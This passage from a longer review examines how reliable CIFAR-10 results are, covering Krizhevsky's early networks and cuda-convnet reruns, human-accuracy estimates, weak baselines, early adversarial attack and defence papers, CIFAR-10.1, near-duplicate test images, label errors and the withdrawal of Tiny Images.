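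With the border, each filter gives a grid of 32 by 32 responses. Krizhevsky shrank it by pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each 4-by-4 square. He used two overlapping sets of squares, 64 in one and 49 in the other, which leaves 113 values per filter. The 64 filters and the global units together pass on

$$64 \times 113 + 1{,}024 = 8{,}256$$

values. He capped these values at 1, because a range of 0 to 6 had encouraged the final network to memorise its training pictures. A second RBM connected all 8,256 values to 9,024 further hidden units.

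Finally, he used the weights of both RBMs to initialize an ordinary classifier and fine-tuned it on the labelled CIFAR-10 training images. His largest networks took 45 hours to pre-train and 36 hours to fine-tune on one graphics card. The table below compares his results for model 4 with the earlier results he cites.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's fully connected deep belief network, 2009 | 65% |
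| Ranzato and Hinton's mcRBM, another kind of Boltzmann machine, 2010 | 71.0% |
| Yu and Zhang's sparse coding, 2010 | 74.5% |
| Model 4, one layer | 70.67% |
| Model 4, one layer with pooling | 75.12% |
| Model 4, two layers | 78.90% |

### How far the manuscript's flaws matter

The manuscript has no venue or date, though its newest reference is from August 2010. It contains several misspellings, and its citation for CIFAR-10 appears as "[?]", which typesetting software prints when it cannot find a reference. The missing citation is harmless because the text describes the dataset well enough to identify it. The lack of peer review could matter more, since a reviewer might have asked for repeated training runs. Krizhevsky gives a single figure for each model, so readers cannot tell how much his results would vary by chance between runs.

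He also compared four of his models on the test set, where they scored 77.27%, 77.46%, 77.56% and 78.90%, and presented the best one as his result. Choosing the highest of several test scores tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, because luck partly determines which model wins. At 79% accuracy, a score on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If all four models were equally good, the highest score would be about 0.4 points too high on average, plus something for luck in training. The claimed improvement over the best earlier result is 4.4 points, and even the worst of the four models beats that result by 2.8. So the selection may have distorted the ranking of the four ways of treating edges, but it cannot account for the improvement over the earlier result.

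In other respects he was stricter than many later users of the dataset. He used a validation set to choose the learning rates and to decide when to stop training. He noted how well the network fitted its training data when validation accuracy peaked, then trained again on the full training set and stopped at the same degree of fit.

The overlap between CIFAR-10 and the pre-training images probably had little effect on the reported accuracy. Krizhevsky reports that 13.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, or about 7,900, are also among the 1.6 million pre-training images. If the overlap is spread evenly, pre-training included about 1,300 of the 10,000 test images. It did not use their labels, so the network could not have memorised the answers. At most, the network learned to represent those images slightly better than others, and they made up less than 0.1% of the pre-training data. Even if this raised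 accuracy on the 1,300 images by five points, the overall score would rise by less than 0.7 points. Krizhevsky did not score the overlapping images separately, which would have settled the matter.

A bigger problem with using 78.9% as a baseline is that the network learned from 1.6 million extra photographs. A later network trained only on the 50,000 labelled images had much less training data, so comparing the scores directly makes the newer method look weaker than it is.

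The manuscript's weakest claim is Krizhevsky's statement that the rise from 75.12% to 78.90% with a second layer demonstrates the need for a deep architecture. The second layer also added about 74.5 million connections, far more than the first layer had, so the comparison does not separate depth from size. A much simpler method by Adam Coates and colleagues soon reached about 80%, as the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy describes in a blog post, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). It sorted small patches of the training images into 4,000 clusters and described each picture by how close its own patches were to the cluster centres. With 1,600 clusters it reached 77%. When the centres were simply patches picked at random from the training images, it still reached 74%, almost the same as the best published result that Krizhevsky had set out to beat. His 4.4-point gain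 over that result was real, but the earlier methods evidently fell well short of what one layer of features could achieve.

Krizhevsky reports no results under attack and mentions no released weights that others could attack now. His home page offers code for a convolutional RBM, with an example of 9-by-9 filters learned from Tiny Images, but this is a different model from the manuscript's, with binary hidden units instead of capped ReLUs. The manuscript can therefore serve as a reference for accuracy only. Its best-known legacy is the capped unit, which programmers still use under the name ReLU6. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, cites the manuscript for it.

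### cuda-convnet and its reruns

Researchers who compared against an early Toronto network usually cited its code. Krizhevsky started the *cuda-convnet* project in June 2011, and its page lists four error rates (the share of test images a network misclassifies).

| Test error | Training time | Altered copies of training images |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 80 seconds | no |
| 18% | 20 minutes | no |
| 13% | 25 minutes | yes |
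| 11% | 75 minutes | yes |

The altered copies are shifted and mirrored training pictures. Throughout training, the networks learn by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients layer by layer. The network with an 18% error rate is three percentage points more accurate on the test images than the 2010 manuscript's best model, and it trained in 20 minutes instead of 81 hours.

The CIFAR-10 results in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their famous 2012 paper) rely on this code. The paper uses CIFAR-10 to justify two design choices before turning to larger images. A four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with an older type of unit. Another four-layer network had a test error of 13% without response normalization, which scales down a unit when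 its neighbours are strongly active, and 11% with it. According to a footnote, there was no room to describe this second network, but the code and parameter files specify it precisely.

A specification in code is more exact than most prose descriptions, but someone who reads only the paper cannot check the comparison. The two error rates match the last two lines of the project's table, where one network trained three times as long as the other. If these are the same networks, part of the improvement may come from longer training rather than normalization.

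Researchers can look up such details only if the files survive. Google closed the service that hosted them, and Krizhevsky moved the successor project, *cuda-convnet2*, to GitHub. Someone else copied the original code there in March 2016, according to the copy's index entry on ecosyste.ms, *ulrichstern/cuda-convnet*. Part of the documentation also survives, including cuda-convnet's *LayerParams* page, which explains the text files that define each network layer by layer. A researcher with those files can rebuild a network in modern software. Running the original program, which Krizhevsky's home page lists under "very outdated stuff", is harder because it was written for graphics cards of about 2010 and for version 4.0 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit.

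Several groups have used other settings to retrain the 18% network, which has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, kept this architecture and used a program to choose nine settings: the number of training passes, the learning rate, four penalties on large weights, and three numbers that control response normalization. The program fitted a statistical model to the results so far, used it to pick the most promising settings to try next, and judged each attempt on images held out from training. The best settings gave a test error of 14.98%, three points lower than Krizhevsky's. They were also quite different from his, with a learning rate about a hundred times smaller.

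Krizhevsky reports this figure, rounded to 15%, on the dataset's download page, next to his own results. It has proved less reliable than its place there suggests. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) tuned the same architecture with a method that tries many settings briefly and continues only with the best. They trained the winner on all 50,000 images for 300 passes and got 17.0%. Snoek's group sent them its best settings on request, but they still could not reproduce 15.0%. For comparison, they cite a third group's result of 17.2%.

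The gap between 15% and 17% is about 200 test images. Both groups used the same test images, so the choice of images does not explain it. A different version of the code could be responsible. In July 2012, a month after Snoek and colleagues posted their paper, Krizhevsky corrected an error that had produced wrong gradients near the edges of images. But the error was in contrast normalization layers, and Snoek and colleagues tuned response normalization layers, so it probably does not explain the gap. Until somebody finds the cause, 17% is the safer estimate of what the architecture can do without altered training images.

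The original 18% looks more secure. All three tuned results beat it, which would be unlikely if Krizhevsky had been lucky or had overstated what the network could do. *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization for Ensemble Learning* (2016) used this network and its reference files specifically to have a reproducible baseline.

The simplest of the four results has some independent support too. BAIR's *Alex's CIFAR-10 tutorial, Caffe style* rebuilds one of Krizhevsky's models in Caffe, UC Berkeley's software framework. Its "quick" version classifies 75.3% of the test images correctly, close to the 74% that cuda-convnet's fastest network achieves. Writing the code from scratch is less reliable. nghiaho12 (2013), a hobbyist who wrote his own graphics-card code, reached 31.1% error after several hours, compared with Krizhevsky's 26% in 80 seconds, and concluded that he must be doing something wrong.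 He had trained on only 40,000 images, which may explain part of the difference.

Papers that used these networks do not always cite their source carefully. Snoek and colleagues credit the 18% network to Krizhevsky's 2009 report, but that report is two years older than cuda-convnet and deals with other models. Only their footnote, which names the definition file, identifies the network. *Distributed Bayesian Learning with Stochastic Natural-gradient Expectation Propagation and the Posterior Server* (2015) likewise identifies its CIFAR-10 network by the URL of a page in the code's documentation. Such references stop working when a website closes, and readers then have to trust that a copy found elsewhere is the same.

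A reproducible CIFAR-10 score still measures accuracy on only one set of 10,000 images. When *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* tested a broad range of models on newly collected images, their accuracy fell by 4% to 10%.

### Karpathy's estimate of human accuracy

The 94% figure for human accuracy on CIFAR-10 is as informal as the manuscript. It comes from the same 2011 blog post. Over a weekend, Karpathy wrote a small program that showed him one test image at a time, labelled 400 images himself, and got about 94% right.

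With a sample of 400, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so Karpathy's long-run accuracy could easily have been anywhere from 92% to 96%. Nobody can calculate a similar range for people in general from one person's results, and Karpathy was also an expert who knew the dataset well. A mistake in this test means only that he disagreed with the official label. He called some pictures "really unfair", and for others he relied on background and colours because he could not make out the object.

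In the same post he guessed that classifiers would struggle to get past 80% and might eventually reach 85% to 90%. By 2015 the best classifiers had reached 95%, and he added a note calling his prediction "way off". The wrong guess does not count against his measurement, but the post was a weekend's exploration.

Karpathy's estimate of 94% human accuracy is good enough to show that a classifier with 80% accuracy was well below human level and that one with 99% is above it, but it cannot support finer comparisons. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of 90% for people viewing attacked images is four points lower, but that difference is not a reliable measure of how much attacks reduce human accuracy. The two figures come from different people looking at different pictures, and the uncertainty in Karpathy's figure alone is a large fraction of the difference.

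### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

A baseline is weak if the same model would do noticeably better with ordinary care. Suppose that a new method has accuracy $A_{new}$, that the published baseline has accuracy $A_{base}$, and that the baseline would improve by $t$ if somebody tuned it as thoroughly as the new method. Then

$$\text{true gain} = (A_{new} - A_{base}) - t.$$

The history of the 18% network gives realistic values for $t$. If a new training method brought the network's error down to 16%, it would be two points better than Krizhevsky's settings and one point better than the 17.0% of Li and colleagues, but one point worse than Snoek's 15.0%. The architecture and test images are the same in all three comparisons, so whether the method appears to help depends entirely on how much effort went into tuning the baseline.

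Cuda-convnet is not the only baseline with a gap of this size. *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2016) used automatic tuning to reduce the error of a small network from a TensorFlow tutorial to about 11%, from about 14% after careful tuning by a human expert. In this case the program also chose the size of the network, and it seems to have selected settings by their test error, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. Still, many papers report gains of less than three percentage points for a new idea.

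Sometimes the baseline differs from the new method in more than the idea under test. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), from Hinton's group, introduced dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step to prevent memorisation. Its CIFAR-10 network without dropout has three convolutional layers with 64 filters each. The network with dropout has an extra layer, on the reasoning that dropout makes it safe to use more parameters. That is sensible if the aim is to build the best classifier, but a reader comparing the two networks cannot tell how much of any difference comes from dropout and how much from the extra layer.

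A careful researcher can instead give the baseline the advantage. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) proposed a new way of computing training steps and tested it on the 18% network against stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. Krizhevsky had tuned the network for the standard method, and other programmers had optimised their software for that method, so the comparison favoured it. The paper could not use cuda-convnet's more accurate networks because they contain a type of layer that the new method could not handle. An early baseline may therefore appear in a paper because it is convenient, even when its own project offers a more accurate network.

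In robustness research, a weak baseline mainly hides how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. Suppose an undefended network reaches 80% clean accuracy but would reach 85% with better training, and the network with a defence also reaches 80%. Researchers can truthfully report that the defence left accuracy unchanged, although anyone who adopts it gives up five points compared with a better-trained undefended network.

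The gain in robust accuracy depends less on how well the baseline was trained when the baseline has no defence. Under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255, an undefended network's robust accuracy is close to zero whether its clean accuracy is 80% or 95%, so better training would hardly change the comparison. The baseline's quality matters more when researchers compare two defences. Both networks then have substantial robust accuracy, and one may be ahead only because it is larger or was tuned for longer. Size is especially important because adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training.

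### The small networks of the first attack and defence papers

The first papers on adversarial attacks used networks not much larger than cuda-convnet's. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a convolutional maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. With ε = 0.1, the network mislabelled about 87% of the CIFAR-10 test images. They had rescaled the pixel values beforehand, so this ε does not correspond to 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and the result is not comparable with modern ones at 8/255. Their adversarial training experiments were on MNIST, so the paper provided no defended CIFAR-10 model for later work to compare against.

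Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that their defence cut the success rate of attacks to below 5% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5% on MNIST. They also reported that it kept the original networks' accuracy and added very little work during training. The CIFAR-10 network was small, with four convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and its clean accuracy was about 80%.

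Success rates like these are easy to misread as robust accuracy. If researchers attack only the images that a network gets right, a 5% success rate leaves a network of 80% clean accuracy with a robust accuracy of

$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.05) = 76\%.$$

The same attack success rate would leave a network with 95% clean accuracy at about 90%. A low success rate can therefore make an inaccurate network seem more robust than it is.

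Their method, defensive distillation, changes how a network turns its raw scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, the probability of that class is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature, and an ordinary network uses $T = 1$. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 when using the second network.

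This last step stopped the attacks. A network trained at $T = 100$ needs raw scores about a hundred times larger than usual to express the same confidence. Suppose the right class leads by 5 after division by the temperature, so its raw lead is 500. At $T = 1$, a wrong class then has a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. Computers usually store these numbers in a format that rounds anything so small to zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to go in, even though the picture may still be very close to one that the network would mislabel.

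Carlini and David Wagner showed this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). They trained networks of the same design, with about the same accuracy, and used an attack that works on the raw scores directly. For a target class $t$, one version of it looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big).$$

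The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while any other class scores higher than the target, and falls to zero once the target's score matches the highest of the others. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Large raw scores flatten the probabilities but not this expression, so the attack always has a gradient to follow. It succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation.

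Distillation preserved clean accuracy and was easy to apply, as claimed, but it did not make the network robust. The defenders' mistake was in the attack they used to test it, not in their choice of a small network. A larger network trained in the same way would have had the same vanishing gradients and looked just as secure. If anything, the shared baseline helped to expose the mistake. Because Carlini and Wagner kept the same architecture and dataset, nobody could attribute their success to an easier target.

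## Whether the test images and labels are sound

Carlini and Wagner could refute defensive distillation on the same dataset used to support it, but shared test images can still be flawed. Some may have wrong labels, repeat training images, or be easier to classify than other photographs of the same things. Researchers have also been choosing models by their scores on the same 10,000 images for years.

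Such flaws matter more when the leading models are close. Croce and colleagues report that in 2021 the top three models on RobustBench for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had robust accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The top two were only 0.69 percentage points apart, or 69 test images, so a flaw that favours one model by 0.7 points could change which one ranks first.

### A second test set from the same source

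Benjamin Recht and colleagues made the most direct check. They repeated the procedure that had produced CIFAR-10, collected about 2,000 new photographs, and ran existing classifiers on them. They described the new set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, and extended the work a year later in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

To build a new test set for "Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?", Recht et al. first looked up every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images, which contains an exact copy of each, to find the search term behind it. The 25 most common terms for each class cover more than 95% of the dataset. The most common are sometimes surprising, such as "stealth bomber" for airplanes and "cassowary" for birds. The researchers matched each term's share in the new test set, because using ordinary airliners and sparrows instead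 would have made it needlessly different from the original.

One author then played the role of the original student labellers. After looking through the CIFAR-10 pictures for each term, this author followed the 2009 instruction sheet to pick about 9,000 candidates from the pictures left in Tiny Images. A second author, in the role of the Toronto researchers, rejected anything unclear. The team removed near-duplicates within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, and checked each new picture's ten closest matches by eye. Nobody ran a classifier on the new pictures until the set was finished, so no model could influence the selection.

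All 34 classifiers in the 2019 paper were less accurate on the new images, by 2.9 to 15.4 percentage points. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Fall in points | Fall on the difficulty scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment, the best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
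| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features, no learned filters | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 0.50 |

The models ranked similarly on both sets. No model moved more than four places, and the top four and bottom five kept their positions. Cuda-convnet was 30th on both.

Recht's team also helped confirm the early baseline. They trained cuda-convnet from Krizhevsky's released code and got 88.5% accuracy, close to the 89% he had reported for his most accurate network. But comparing newer networks with cuda-convnet on the original test set understates their improvement. The best model leads it by 9.9 points on the original images and by 18.0 on the new ones.

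### Overfitting or harder images

There are two main explanations for the falls, and they have very different consequences. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular 10,000 test images, much of the apparent progress since 2010 would be false. If the new pictures are simply a little harder, the progress is real but the accuracy figures describe only one set of pictures. Recht and colleagues separate the possibilities by splitting the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

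$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are the error rates it would have on unlimited pictures from the old and new distributions. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test set, the second measures the effect of the shift between distributions, and the last measures chance variation in sampling. Chance variation is too small to explain the drops in accuracy, since an accuracy near 90% on 2,000 pictures has a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

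One model's scores cannot separate overfitting from a shift, but many models' scores can help. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the test set, so if overfitting were the cause, they should have lost more than earlier ones. They lost less. Across the 34 models, accuracy on the new set follows

$$\text{acc}_{new} = 1.69 \times \text{acc}_{orig} - 72.7\%,$$

which means that each point gained on the old images brought about 1.7 points on the new ones. Even tiny gains could be real. Cutout, a training method that blanks out a square of each picture, added 0.12 points to one network's original score and about 1.5 points to its score on CIFAR-10.1.

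Recht's team concludes that a shift in the images is the leading explanation for the drop in accuracy. They also write that models become more robust to the shift as they become more accurate, but this depends on how one measures the drop. The best model did worse than the older cuda-convnet by relative increase in error rate. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cuda-convnet's only doubled.

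The team's own model of the pattern suggests a better scale. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, that difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that each classifier has a skill $s$. If the chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty along the normal curve's cumulative function Φ, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

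If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount and equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$ should fall by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table gives this fall, calculated from the published accuracies. It is almost identical for cuda-convnet and for a network that makes one-seventh as many errors. For all 34 models it lies between about 0.40 and 0.57, with little sign of a trend. So the newer networks seem to be no more overfitted than the old ones, and no more robust to harder pictures. They lose fewer percentage points of accuracy because fewer pictures are near the limit of what they can classify.

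This pattern does not rule out every kind of overfitting. The same pattern would appear if tuning on the test set had inflated all scores by a similar amount. In that case, the reported accuracies would be too high, but the models' rankings would not change.

Nobody has found exactly what makes the new pictures harder. Retuning a VGG network raised its score on them only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new pictures to its training data raised its accuracy on the other half by at most half a point. Networks trained to tell old test pictures from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that had defeated the most models, 500 old and 115 new, without knowing which were which. On average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones, so the difficulty may affect only machines, but the experiment was small and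 is reported as preliminary.

Slight differences in how people select pictures could be enough to change measured accuracy. When Recht's team made three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, average accuracy varied by about 14 percentage points across the sets. The easiest set contained the pictures that most labellers had accepted for their class. The Toronto students in 2008 may have chosen slightly clearer pictures than two Berkeley researchers did ten years later.

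### The new images under attack

These findings are about clean accuracy. The 2019 paper tests only one robust model, the best-known adversarially trained network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its clean accuracy fell almost exactly as the line for ordinary models predicts, so training against small pixel changes gave it no extra protection against slightly harder photographs.

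Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their collection of defended models and found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on variants of it, including CIFAR-10.1. This is the most relevant evidence for ranking, because it suggests that defences which do well on the standard images also do well on images that nobody used to develop them. But a correlation across dozens of models does not settle the order of the top few. If two models give different results on 10% of CIFAR-10.1's 2,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, as large as the leader's margin in 2021.

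The fall in accuracy, in percentage points, is probably larger under attack than on clean images. A shift in difficulty mostly affects pictures that a model only just gets right, and a model with 67% robust accuracy has many more of these than one with 92% clean accuracy. For the 2021 leader, a fall of 0.45 on the difficulty scale would roughly mean a drop in clean accuracy from 92.2% to 83% and in robust accuracy from 66.6% to 49%, a loss of about 17 points. This projection assumes that attacked pictures get harder by the same amount as clean ones, which could easily be wrong. If the real loss is even half as large, a published robust accuracy is not a reliable forecast for other small photographs of the same ten classes.

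*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives another reason to expect larger effects under attack. It reports that altering MNIST and CIFAR-10 images while preserving their content could drastically change the robustness of adversarially trained models. Retraining on the altered images did not reliably restore the original robustness. The paper questions whether a single dataset can represent others well enough to compare training methods. CIFAR-10.1 is a much gentler test, since its makers tried to keep everything the same as in CIFAR-10.

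Some robustness researchers have used CIFAR-10.1 to check whether a classifier's success on the standard test images comes from years of reusing those images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports on classifiers trained only on adversarially perturbed images whose labels look wrong to people. Two of them scored 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, far above the 10% expected from guessing and higher than the trend line for ordinary models predicted. The check takes little compute because it needs no new training.

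### Test images that repeat training images

A classifier can memorise its training pictures, so a test picture nearly identical to one of them measures memory. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such pictures. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used its internal features, which change little when a picture is shifted or recoloured, to find the closest training picture for each test picture. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row that were clearly different.

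"Do We Train on Test Data?" found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. None were exact copies. Most came from the same original photograph with different colours, cropping or scale, and the rest were different photographs that look almost alike. The 2009 duplicate filter compared pixel values, which even a small shift changes a lot, so it could easily miss these duplicates.

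Recht and colleagues estimated that about 800 test images, or 8%, have near-duplicates. They checked ten neighbours for each test image, where Barz and Denzler checked one, and counted any pair showing the same object in the same pose, even if one image was stretched or zoomed. Telling a near-duplicate from a similar image takes judgement, so it makes sense to treat Barz and Denzler's 3% and Recht and colleagues' 8% as a range.

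The duplicates have only a small effect on clean accuracy. Barz and Denzler replaced them with new pictures from Tiny Images to make ciFAIR-10, and the error rates of the six networks they tested rose by 0.41 percentage points on average. Two networks swapped ranks, but they had been only 0.01 points apart, or one test image. They describe the effect in their abstract as a drop of 9% to 14% relative to the original performance. That range also covers CIFAR-100, and it sounds more alarming than a change from 3.6% to 4.0% error.

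Duplicates could matter more under attack. Let $d$ be the share of duplicates, $r_d$ a model's accuracy on them, and $r_o$ its accuracy on the other test images. The duplicates then raise its score by

$$d \times (r_d - r_o).$$

On clean images the gain is small because $r_o$ is already high. Recht's team calculated it for a network with 93% accuracy. If 8% of the test images are duplicates and the network classifies all of them correctly, its accuracy on the rest is 92.4%, so the duplicates add 0.6 points. If a model with 66.56% robust accuracy withstands every attack on a duplicate, the gain is 2.9 points with 8% duplicates and 1.0 point with the 286 that Barz and Denzler found in the training set. Both gains exceed the 2021 leader's margin.

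These are upper limits, because adversarially trained models don't withstand every attack even on their own training pictures. Many defenders also stop training early to keep the gap between training and test performance small. The 286 duplicates alone could account for the 2021 leader's lead only if it withstood attacks on 69 more of them than its rival did. That is unlikely, since the two models shared an architecture and both trained on extra data. Such a gap is more plausible between models trained in very different ways. Croce and colleagues tested how easily an observer can tell a robust model's training pictures from its test pictures. They found large differences between models, mostly explained by how much better each model did on its training data than on its test data.

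Neither Barz and Denzler nor Recht's team attacked their models on the duplicates. Anyone with a downloaded model could, because ciFAIR-10 and the list of duplicates are public. The duplicates are unevenly spread, with 59 among the frogs and 11 among the cats, so they could distort comparisons between classes more than overall scores. They don't explain every difference between classes, since deer have 40 duplicates, the fourth-highest number, and still lose an unusual amount of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks in Croce and colleagues' results.

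### Wrong labels and doubtful ones

Wrong labels are rarer than near-duplicates. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten datasets for wrong labels using confident learning. In this method, a network that hasn't trained on a given test picture assigns it a probability for every class. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many pictures, choosing those where another class's probability most exceeds that of the given label. It flagged 275 test pictures in CIFAR-10.

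Five paid workers then looked at each flagged picture and chose the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The study counted the given label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. This left 54 errors, or 0.54% of the test set, compared with 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for ImageNet.

In only 18 of the 54 confirmed "errors" did most workers agree that the network's suggestion was the right label. In four, most agreed that neither label fitted, and in the other 32 no answer had a majority. So most of the 54 are pictures that people cannot agree about, and for these a corrected label would be no more reliable than the old one.

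However, the method can miss errors that the network also makes. Northcutt and colleagues checked this on ImageNet, where experts found label problems in about 16% of a sample of unflagged pictures. That raised the estimate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. They didn't do this check on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet figure can't simply be applied to it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, and more than half of the problems in the unflagged sample were pictures to which both labels applied. CIFAR-10's ten classes were chosen not to overlap, and the workers found no picture there that fitted two of them. The true number of errors in CIFAR-10 is probably above 54, but it is unknown by how much.

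Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of 13 CIFAR-10 models. On the 18 images whose labels could be corrected, however, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often and the right ones less often than smaller networks did. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 if such images became about five percentage points more common. They now make up 0.18% of the test set, so the finding matters more for datasets with more label errors than for CIFAR-10. It is also based on a few networks' predictions for 18 images.

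Label errors should lower a model's accuracy slightly less under attack than on clean images, because a wrong label lowers the score only when the model gives the right answer. A perfect classifier would lose 0.54 points on clean images. A model that withstands attacks on two-thirds of all images would lose about 0.36 points, and probably less, since doubtful images tend to be the easiest to push into another class. The 54 known errors could not have decided the 2021 ranking, because removing them from the test set could have reduced the leader's margin of 69 images by at most 54.

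Doubtful images are more common than confirmed errors. The nine students in Recht's experiment agreed with the official label on only 77% of the 500 hardest original test images. An average student therefore disagreed with about 115 labels, or 1.1% of the whole test set, not counting any disagreements over the other 9,500 images. Some of those disagreements were surely the student's mistake.

A single label cannot show that people disagree about what an image contains. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Joshua Peterson and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10H, which gives the proportion of people who chose each label for each CIFAR-10 test image. If 60 people in 100 call a blurry animal a cat and 40 call it a dog, the label becomes 60% cat and 40% dog. Peterson's team trained several networks on these proportions and argued that this made them more robust. Researchers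 who do the same need to test their networks on other images, because CIFAR-10H covers the standard test set.

CIFAR-10H can also make robust accuracy easier to interpret. If an attack changes a defended model's answer from cat to dog on the picture above, the failure matters little, since 40% of people gave that answer without any attack. The same change on a picture that everyone calls a cat is a clear failure. Reporting robust accuracy separately for pictures that nearly everyone labels the same way would distinguish the two cases without extra computation, since the attack has to run on every picture anyway.

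### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, a collection that its makers withdrew in 2020. Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu had examined the collection for *Large image datasets* (2020), which lists it as having 79 million images in 76,000 categories, and no images whose subjects had consented. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that they found racist and misogynistic slurs among the categories. The slurs came from WordNet, the source of the search terms. A closer look also found pornographic pictures taken without consent. The makers explained that the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to check it by eye.

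This problem is much smaller in CIFAR-10, where people looked at every picture and accepted only clear examples of ten harmless classes. CIFAR-10 did inherit the lack of consent, since nobody asked the photographers or the people who happen to appear in a picture, such as a rider on a horse. The withdrawal doesn't affect the accuracy of any label or score, and CIFAR-10 itself remains available.

The withdrawal of Tiny Images makes CIFAR-10 harder to check, because both Recht's team and Barz and Denzler took their new pictures from that collection. Researchers can still use the two finished test sets, but they cannot make a third in the same way without a copy of Tiny Images. This is a particular problem for robustness research, which could use a new set of 10,000 images to distinguish models whose accuracies differ by less than a percentage point.

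The withdrawal also affects robustness research more than ordinary classification because defences benefit so much from extra training images. Many of the leading models in Croce and colleagues' 2021 list trained on a set that Yair Carmon and colleagues had selected from Tiny Images. The best entry without outside photographs was about two points behind the leader, though it also had a different architecture. A laboratory that wants to repeat the older results exactly needs images from a collection that its makers have withdrawn.

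Training on Tiny Images also risks training on the test set, because the collection contains every CIFAR-10 test image. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed every picture whose pixel values were very close to those of a test image, then used two measures of visual similarity to find less exact copies. For CIFAR-10, this filtering removed about 24,000 pictures, including the 10,000 test images. Under a looser definition used in other work, nearly 14 million pictures would have counted as near-duplicates of the test images.

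The choice of filter can therefore affect a robust accuracy score. If a model withstands attacks on 66% of the test images it hasn't trained on, each 1% of the test set that leaks into its training data can add up to 0.34 points, the maximum being reached if the model learns to withstand every attack on the leaked images. In that case, about 200 leaked images could produce a lead of 0.69 points. Two defences that both report training on "extra data from Tiny Images" are comparable only if test images were removed equally well from both training sets, and readers can check that only if the lists of extra images are public.

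## Whether robust accuracy scores can be trusted and compared

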